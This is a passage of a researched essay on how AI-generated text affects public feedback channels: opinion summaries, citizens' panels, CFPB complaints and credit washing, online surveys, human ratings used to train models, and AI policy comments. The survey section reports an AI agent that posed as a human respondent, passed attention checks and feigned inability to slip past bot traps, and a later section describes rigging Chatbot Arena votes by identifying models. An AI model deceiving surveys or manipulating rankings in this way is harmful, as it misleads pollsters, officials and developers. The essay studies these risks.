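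*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 written opinions from Americans on ten public questions and had 18 models summarise them. The summaries consistently underrepresented minority views, which gives some reason to worry that an official who reads only a summary would think people agreed more than they did.

The researchers scored the summaries with a small model they had trained on 3,600 human evaluations. On 900 other evaluations held out from training, its scores correlated with people's ratings at about 0.48 (1 would be perfect agreement), so the exact size of the bias is uncertain. General-purpose models were worse judges, with correlations of at most 0.4. An agency that used one of them to rank summaries or comments would get an order that many people disagreed with.

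*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) distinguishes summaries that leave a group out from those that include the group but misstate its position. The paper cites earlier research in which small, older models favoured left-of-centre opinions when summarising social media posts. Newer models may not share that bias, but Kim, Janssen and colleagues found that these models also summarised the same comment less faithfully when it appeared to come from a street vendor.

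Both failures are hard to notice from outside, since the person whose comment disappears sees only that the agency received it. Sorting is safer, but saves less time, when the model only decides the order of reading, as Clarkesworld's software does, and a person eventually looks at everything.

### Citizens' panels and online deliberation

An institution can also choose whom to ask instead of waiting for people to write in. For a citizens' panel, organisers typically invite thousands of randomly chosen households. They then draw perhaps 100 people from those who accept, using a lottery designed so that the group matches the population in age, sex, region and education. Members hear from experts and campaigners over several weekends, discuss the question in small groups, and vote on recommendations.

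Ireland's Citizens' Assembly of 2016–2018 had 99 such members and a chair. It recommended much more liberal abortion laws, and about two-thirds of voters approved the change in a May 2018 referendum, which suggests that the members' views weren't far from the public's.

A language model can't flood a panel, because nobody can join without an invitation. A panel also gives a much better picture of what people think than an inbox does. If 100 people are a random sample, their votes should usually be within ten percentage points of the population's. Nobody can calculate such a margin for 20,000 emails from whoever a campaign reached. But the sample is never quite random. If only 5% of households accept, the members probably have more free time and more interest in politics than their neighbours, even if the two groups match in age.

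A panel chosen by lot excludes almost everyone. In the South Coast district, which has 17 million people, each resident would have about a 1 in 170,000 chance of a place on a panel of 100. Such a panel could have told the board what residents thought of paying more for a water heater, once they had heard the arguments. It would be very unlikely to include the one engineer who knows that a particular heat pump fails in small flats. The organisers also choose the question, whereas an open inbox lets people raise problems that nobody asked about. Ireland's assembly partly addressed these problems by also inviting written submissions, but it then had thousands to read on abortion.

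Structured online deliberation stays open to the public but limits what people can send. On Polis, a free program that Taiwan used in 2015 to discuss how to regulate Uber, people submit short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on other people's. They can't reply to one another. The software groups people who vote alike and highlights statements that win support in every group.

Voting on short statements makes repeated opinions much easier to handle. Ten thousand people who share an opinion can vote for one statement instead of sending ten thousand letters, and an official can read the whole list of statements in an afternoon. The participants are still volunteers, so the results don't represent the public, and the statements are too short to include evidence such as a hydrologist's data.

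Fake accounts also do more harm on Polis than in a federal docket, because Polis counts votes, which an agency doesn't have to do. Adler and colleagues recall an online contest to name a Mountain Dew flavour, in which a slogan praising Hitler became a leading entry and the organisers had to take the contest down. A government that let such votes influence a decision would need to limit each person to one account, and would again have to choose between the identity checks described above.

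## Complaints, surveys and ratings: the human feedback that oversight uses

People who write in can choose what to raise, unlike members of a citizens' panel. They may supply a fact officials lacked, or warn of a harm months before it appears in statistics. Officials also use the submissions to judge what people want, and people who had a chance to object may find it easier to accept the result.

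Generated text affects these uses differently. A correct fact is just as useful in a generated letter as in a handwritten one. But an official can learn much less from a count of letters once anyone can produce another thousand for a few dollars, and the people named as senders haven't consented to anything if they never took part.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz compared two ways for Congress to supervise federal agencies. In police-patrol oversight, legislators and their staff look for problems by inspecting a sample of an agency's work through audits, hearings and visits. In fire-alarm oversight, they set up procedures that let affected people and interest groups complain, and investigate when somebody does.

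McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress had good reason to prefer alarms to patrols, although critics had accused it of neglecting oversight because it ran so few. A patrol spends much of its time on conduct that harms nobody, and it misses violations outside the sample. People who complain find the violations themselves, at their own expense.

Complaints can alert a regulator to a problem only if false alarms are fairly rare. Suppose a regulator receives about 200 complaints a month about a lender, give or take 15. If the lender starts charging an illegal fee and 60 more people complain, the jump stands out. If online campaigns also send between 3,000 and 5,000 form letters about the same lender each month, nobody will notice another 60 in the total. The regulator would have to separate out the form letters first, or go back to sending inspectors, which costs much more.

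### The rise in complaints to the CFPB

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, runs one of the largest complaint-based oversight systems in government. Anyone can submit a complaint about a bank, lender or debt collector through a form. The bureau usually forwards it to the company within a day, and the company should respond within 15 days, or 60 if it needs longer.

Chen (2026), in *Generative AI Complaints to CFPB Rose Fivefold*, reports that complaints had increased fivefold by September 2026 and that AI-assisted filings from ordinary people drove the rise. Chen's source is the researcher Chris Schmitz, but Schmitz and two colleagues were far more cautious in their August paper, *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026). They collected 84 cases from 11 jurisdictions in which officials or reputable outsiders had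 blamed AI for a surge in demand. They state that their method can't show how much of any surge AI caused, and note that some of the surges began before ChatGPT. Because they included only cases where somebody had already blamed AI, the collection couldn't have shown that AI wasn't the cause.

The increase itself is real. The table uses figures from the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026).

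| Year | Complaints | Average growth per year since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 352,400 | |
| 2021 | 994,000 | 68% |
| 2023 | 1,657,600 | 29% |
| 2024 | 3,187,900 | 92% |
| 2025 | 6,635,400 | 108% |

The bureau received about 1.3 million complaints in 2022, so "fivefold" is roughly right for the period from ChatGPT's release to the end of 2025. But before ChatGPT, complaints were already growing by 68% a year, and they grew more slowly over the two-year period in which it was released. The surge started in 2024, and any explanation based on AI has to account for that timing.

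The 6.6 million complaints also came from a smaller number of people. The form for complaints about credit reports lets someone name up to four companies at once, so a person who disputes one unpaid bill with the lender and all three national credit bureaus (Equifax, Experian and TransUnion) generates four complaints.

### Credit repair and copied letters

Credit reporting accounted for 88% of the complaints in 2025. According to the annual report, complaints about credit reports were 182% above the monthly average for the previous two years, compared with 69% for checking accounts and 38% for ordinary credit cards. A chatbot can write a letter about an overdraft fee as easily as one about a credit report, so if easier writing were the main cause, the increases should have been more similar.

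One big difference is that people will pay to have bad entries removed from their credit reports. Credit-repair firms dispute entries for customers, and some firms dispute accurate ones. In "credit washing", a borrower falsely blames a debt on identity theft, because the law requires a credit bureau to block such an entry within four business days of receiving the right paperwork.

In *How the CFPB Complaint Database Was Overrun by Credit Washers*, the fraud blogger McKenna (2026) compared all 3.8 million complaint descriptions that the bureau had published by July 2026. Claude Fable 5, a language model, prepared the results and wrote them up for McKenna. After details such as dates and dollar amounts were replaced with placeholders, 43% of the descriptions were word-for-word copies of at least one other. This share rose from 3.2% in 2015 to 59.3% in 2025. Nearly a quarter of all the published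 descriptions came from 204 letters and their close variants.

Much of this copying did not require a language model. Letters that appeared across several states made up about 10% of the longer descriptions in 2020 and 36% in 2022, nearly all of them written before ChatGPT came out. One letter, which misquotes a court case from 1926, had circulated for years before it appeared in a TikTok video in November 2024. People filed 28,263 complaints with its wording in 2025. In another group of 8,397 complaints, somebody had used a crude program that swapped words for synonyms and turned plain English into nonsense.

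McKenna found 103 descriptions that still had a chatbot's opening line, including one that began "ChatGPT said". The number written with AI is certainly higher, since most people would delete such a line. McKenna is surely right that AI also wrote a letter that begins "In the quiet humdrum of everyday life" and appears 5,097 times, word for word. Someone may have asked a chatbot for it once, and the rest may be ordinary copies.

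A copied letter can still describe a real problem. Two of the templates were the Federal Trade Commission's sample dispute letter with "dispute" changed to "delete". In a study the commission published in 2013, about one in five people disputed a mistake on at least one of their credit reports and had a credit bureau correct it.

News also affects the number of complaints. The day after the CFPB announced action against the company behind Cash App in January 2025, the bureau received 9,793 copies of the same letter about Cash App. American Banker's *CFPB complaints skyrocket amid efforts to defund, cut staff* names a viral TikTok scam as another likely cause of that year's increase.

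In a June 2026 statement, the CFPB blamed credit-repair firms, social media influencers, AI tools and new businesses that dispute accurate entries. It didn't estimate how much each contributed, and these causes overlap. A credit-repair firm may use AI to reword its letters, and an influencer may tell followers to have a chatbot write one.

### How many complaints involve AI

In *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, Shin, Kim and Shin (2026) ran an AI detector on 1.1 million complaints sent between March 2015 and March 2024. They counted only complaints that the detector scored as at least 99% likely to involve AI. The share of these complaints was close to zero before ChatGPT and reached 9.8% in March 2024. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimated that about 18% of the text in complaints was AI-assisted by August 2024.

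These estimates limit how much of the growth AI can explain, at least for 2024. Suppose that 18% of that year's complaints were written with AI and that none of them would have been sent without it. Even on this generous assumption, AI would account for about 574,000 complaints, a little over a third of that year's increase of 1.53 million. The true share of AI use could be higher, since detectors miss some generated text and only about a fifth of complaints have a published description to test. Neither study covers 2025, when the number of complaints doubled again.

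AI-assisted complaints seem to succeed more often. In Shin and colleagues' data, companies gave some form of relief, such as a refund or a corrected record, in 49.3% of the complaints that probably involved AI and 39.9% of those that probably didn't. But people who use AI may differ from people who don't, so the researchers needed something that affects whether people use AI without otherwise affecting how a company responds. They chose two features of a person's ZIP code, the share of homes with internet access and the share of residents who speak a language other than English at home. Using this method, they estimated that AI raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points.

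The method fails if those neighbourhoods differ in some other way that affects relief, and the amount of credit-repair activity is an obvious possibility. McKenna found that template complaints were most concentrated around Dallas, Houston, south Atlanta and South Florida, several of which have large Spanish-speaking populations. Shin and colleagues found that the two ZIP code features did not predict relief before language models were available, which supports the method, but credit-repair firms may have spread in the same places afterwards.

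Their experiments avoid this problem. In three of them, a total of 1,010 participants played complaint handlers and read complaints that gave the same facts in different words. They were more likely to offer relief when a language model had improved the presentation. The participants didn't have to pay the refunds, so the size of the effect at a real bank may differ.

McKenna reports a much larger advantage for templates, 45.8% of which ended in non-monetary relief, compared with 20.6% of other complaints. Part of the gap comes from what the complaints were about. About 90% of the template complaints named one of the three credit bureaus, compared with 40% of the rest. In 2025, companies granted non-monetary relief in about 40% of credit reporting complaints and about 15% of others. The difference in targets alone would produce a gap of about 12 points, roughly half of what McKenna found.

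### The case for AI-assisted complaints

The strongest argument against treating AI-generated complaints as a problem is that the old system already excluded people. Filing a complaint takes time, confidence and usually good written English. Someone who works two jobs and has an incorrect debt on their credit report may never file one. If a chatbot lets that person explain the mistake in ten minutes, the regulator can learn about a real error, which is the purpose of collecting complaints.

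Making it easier to complain has had this effect before. Schmitz and colleagues cite research from Boston, where an app for requesting city services led to a 33% increase in reports. That increase doesn't mean that the city had a third more potholes or that the new reports were fake. Some governments tolerate difficult forms, or keep them on purpose, because the difficulty holds down demand. A surge in complaints may therefore partly reflect needs that had gone unreported because of the forms.

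Evidence from the CFPB supports this argument. After ChatGPT's release, AI use in complaints rose first in areas where more people spoke a language other than English at home. Shin and colleagues also infer that the people who used AI would otherwise have been less likely than average to get relief, and call language models an "equalizer". Liang and colleagues found somewhat more AI-assisted text in complaints from less-educated areas, but less in those from outside cities. A rule that discarded generated complaints would therefore have most affected people the bureau especially needed to hear from.

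If companies respond to polish, someone who writes a plain, accurate complaint without AI is now at a disadvantage. But once nearly everyone's complaints are polished, companies may stop giving weight to polish, much as employers on Freelancer.com relied less on cover letters. People would still benefit from help understanding the rules and stating the relevant facts.

The access argument doesn't cover credit washing either. A borrower who uses AI to deny a genuine debt gains at the expense of lenders and, indirectly, of other borrowers. But a detector can't distinguish this borrower from someone with a real grievance who needed help with the letter. The bureau would have to check the claim itself, or look for the same letter arriving from hundreds of customers.

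### The bureau's new barriers

On 4 February 2026 the CFPB began warning people not to complain about a credit report until they had disputed the error with the credit bureau. According to Banking Dive, they must then wait 45 days or until the dispute is over, and attest that they have done so. The notice says that anyone who complains too early is "impeding the system from serving other consumers". In June the CFPB added two-factor authentication, which requires people creating an account to confirm an email address and a mobile phone number.

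The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, objects in *New Actions Targeted at Discouraging People from Challenging the Big Three* that this makes it harder to get help. Someone fleeing an abusive partner, for instance, may have no phone that is safe to use. In National Mortgage News' *Experts weigh whether CFPB database tweaks help or hurt*, one expert has a similar worry about people who already face barriers, though another expects the changes to reduce the volume of complaints. Credit-repair firms can presumably manage both the phone numbers and the wait, so the new rules may deter ordinary people more than the firms.

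Schmitz and colleagues find that governments made submission harder in 17% of cases, for example by considering fees for freedom-of-information requests in Australia or blocking IP addresses in a Japanese consultation. They expect such measures to work against most surges, but warn that the measures deter poorer and less digitally skilled people most. In a quarter of cases, governments instead introduced their own AI tools, usually for one step of the work.

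The bureau made its largest retreat on 14 August 2026, when it announced that it would stop publishing people's own descriptions of their complaints. Berry (2026), in *CFPB will no longer publish consumer complaint narratives*, reports that the bureau's reason was concern that the information was one-sided. The information would be just as one-sided if people had written every complaint without AI. Financial companies had long wanted the bureau to remove unsubstantiated complaints, and the administration had been trying to cut the bureau's funding and staff. ProPublica's *Dispatches* (2026) treats the decision as part of a friendlier approach to business. Generated text may have made the decision easier to defend, but it probably wasn't the main cause.

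Outsiders could answer the questions in this dispute because the bureau published complaint descriptions. Shin, Liang and McKenna all worked from those descriptions, and without them nobody outside the bureau can repeat their analyses on new complaints. Law360's *CFPB Will No Longer Post Narratives In Complaint Database* reports that the bureau is also dropping its data visualizations and consumer advocates expect patterns of misconduct to become harder to see. In December the Government Accountability Office said that the bureau had not answered its questions about how the bureau maintains and analyses complaint data. The bureau's general counsel called this a "non-existent issue", according to FedScoop's *CFPB dodges GAO questions about data reliability, complaint database* (2026).

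The best evidence that the flood has damaged oversight is the bureau's June statement that it "cannot rely upon" the complaint data to reflect what consumers experience. The bureau cites abuse of the system, but also credit bureaus' inconsistent use of the category "closed with non-monetary relief", which has nothing to do with who writes the complaints. The bureau also had a political interest in playing down complaints. A scandal that officials noticed later than they would have in 2019 would be a clear measure of harm, but nobody seems to have documented one.

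In some places, a smaller share of complaints now ends in relief. *The Broken CFPB Has Abandoned the United States*, a collection of state figures from the advocacy group Consumer Federation of America, shows that complaints from Alabama rose by 106% while the share that ended in relief fell from 49% to 35%. Weaker complaints, weaker enforcement or changed definitions could explain the fall.

### AI respondents in online surveys

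Officials who distrust the messages they receive can commission a survey, but many surveys also recruit volunteers online and pay them a small sum per questionnaire. In November 2025, Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, published a demonstration that an AI agent could complete such surveys undetected. The agent took on a persona with an age, income and education, kept track of its earlier answers, and wrote like someone with that education.

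Survey firms use attention checks, such as telling respondents to choose "strongly disagree" whatever they think, to catch careless people and simple bots. Westwood's agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 such checks. Other questions are meant to catch machines by asking for something a language model can easily do and almost no person can. The agent avoided these traps by pretending it couldn't do the task.

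Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 fake answers would have changed the apparent leader in seven national polls before the 2024 presidential election. At about five cents each, 52 answers would have cost less than three dollars. In a poll of 1,500 people, for example, a candidate ahead by 49% to 47% leads by 30 people, so adding 31 fake supporters of the other candidate would reverse the lead.

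The numbers are small partly because the election was close. A poll of that size has a margin of error of about five points on the lead, so a careful pollster would already have called the race a tie. Reversing a ten-point lead would take 151 fake answers, about a tenth of the sample, and would still cost less than eight dollars. On a question about an obscure regulation, there may be no other poll to contradict the false result.

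Westwood showed that the fraud is possible, but not how common it is in real polls. There is better evidence of a milder problem. Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero surveyed people on Prolific, a site that recruits research participants, and 34% said they had used a language model to help answer open-ended questions. They also found that models' answers were more alike and more positive than people's, especially about social groups, so a researcher studying prejudice could easily underestimate it.

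Online surveys had unreliable respondents long before AI agents could answer them. In a 2022 test by the Pew Research Center, 12% of respondents under 30 in a volunteer sample claimed to be licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. At least for older polls, people clicking at random to collect the payment are a simpler explanation for strange results than AI agents.

Survey researchers' main defence is to stop relying on volunteers. Pew recruits its regular panel by writing to randomly chosen home addresses, so nobody can sign up a thousand invented people. A real panel member could still let an agent fill in the questionnaire, but that would corrupt only one response. Recruiting this way is much more expensive, so students and small charities will probably keep using volunteer samples. Survey firms can also check identities, but this reduces privacy and access, as described earlier.

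### Ratings that shape AI models

AI developers have lost much of the free public advice that Stack Overflow used to supply, but they also pay people for their judgements. In a common method, a rater sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. The developer trains a second model to score answers so that the scores predict raters' choices. If answers A and B have scores *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 1/(1 + e^(*b* − *a*)). Equal scores give 50%, and a one-point lead for A gives 73%. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score highly.

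This works as intended only if raters give their own opinions. Suppose 80% of people prefer answer A, giving it a lead of about 1.4 points. If 30% of raters secretly ask a chatbot that always picks B, only 56% of the ratings favour A, and its lead shrinks to 0.24 points. If the chatbot picks A 80% of the time, as people do, the lead doesn't change. The damage therefore depends on where models and people disagree, which is where developers most need human ratings.

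In 2023 Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West paid 44 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarise medical research abstracts. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. In a larger follow-up study on Prolific, they and several colleagues estimated about 30%. That share fell by about half when they asked workers not to use a model and made using one inconvenient, for instance by disabling copy and paste. But summaries from workers asked not to use a model contained less of the essential information.

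In both experiments, people wrote summaries, which takes much more effort than choosing between two answers, so the results don't show how often raters use AI when they compare answers. Developers rarely publish such figures. Developers also use AI judges openly, as Anthropic did when it trained models with AI feedback based on a written set of principles, and in those cases they know the ratings come from AI. But when raters use AI without disclosing it, a developer may believe it has checked a model against human opinion when it has partly checked it against another model.

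Volunteers also rate models on Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena. Visitors compare answers from two unnamed models, and their votes determine a widely quoted ranking. In 2025 a team including Yangsibo Huang and Nicholas Carlini showed that an attacker could identify which model had written an answer more than 95% of the time, and use this to vote consistently for a chosen model. In an offline simulation, roughly a thousand such votes changed the ranking. The researchers worked with the site's developers on defences and did not claim to have caught anyone manipulating votes this way.

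In the better-documented distortion of the ranking, the votes came from real people, but only some of the results became public. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 study, found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models on the site before releasing Llama 4. If the scores of 27 equally good models vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest-scoring one will appear about 20 points better than it is. The site's operators disputed parts of the study.

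### Public comments on AI policy

In February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public what should go into a national AI Action Plan, and it received 10,068 comments by the March deadline. In its comment, OpenAI asked for federal rules that would override state AI laws and for freedom to train models on copyrighted work. More than 400 people from film, television and music signed a letter opposing the copyright request. The plan, published that July, discouraged federal AI funding for states with burdensome AI rules and did not address copyright. OpenAI got something close to one of its requests, but the administration already wanted less regulation of AI, so this is weak evidence that the comment influenced the plan.

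Most public comments on AI policy are short. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* gathered 13,698 comments on 40 federal AI dockets and set aside 10,452 of them because they were under two pages long. Individuals sent about 80% of these short comments. Among the 2,664 comments left at the end, businesses were the largest group, with 709.

Among comments of equal length, those from universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as those from businesses, and those from individuals cited the fewest. This counts against the idea that AI companies overwhelm regulators with technical evidence, at least in public comments. The companies can also lobby in private, which the dockets don't show. About 42% of the research papers that commenters cited were still preprints at the time, so the problems at arXiv can reach regulators through these citations.

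Excluding short comments made sense for a study of citations. An official who excluded them would lose blunt, useful paragraphs and keep AI-generated briefs with thirty references, and a sorting model might do the same.

Expert groups can still contribute something that a large number of letters can't. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission invited comments on a proposed policy statement that would treat some AI systems as deceptive if their developers had put other aims ahead of accuracy. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), three advocacy groups, replied that the commission assumed each model has a neutral version that developers then distort. They argued that no such version exists, because making a model useful involves human ratings and other choices at every stage. They also argued that the policy would violate the First Amendment.
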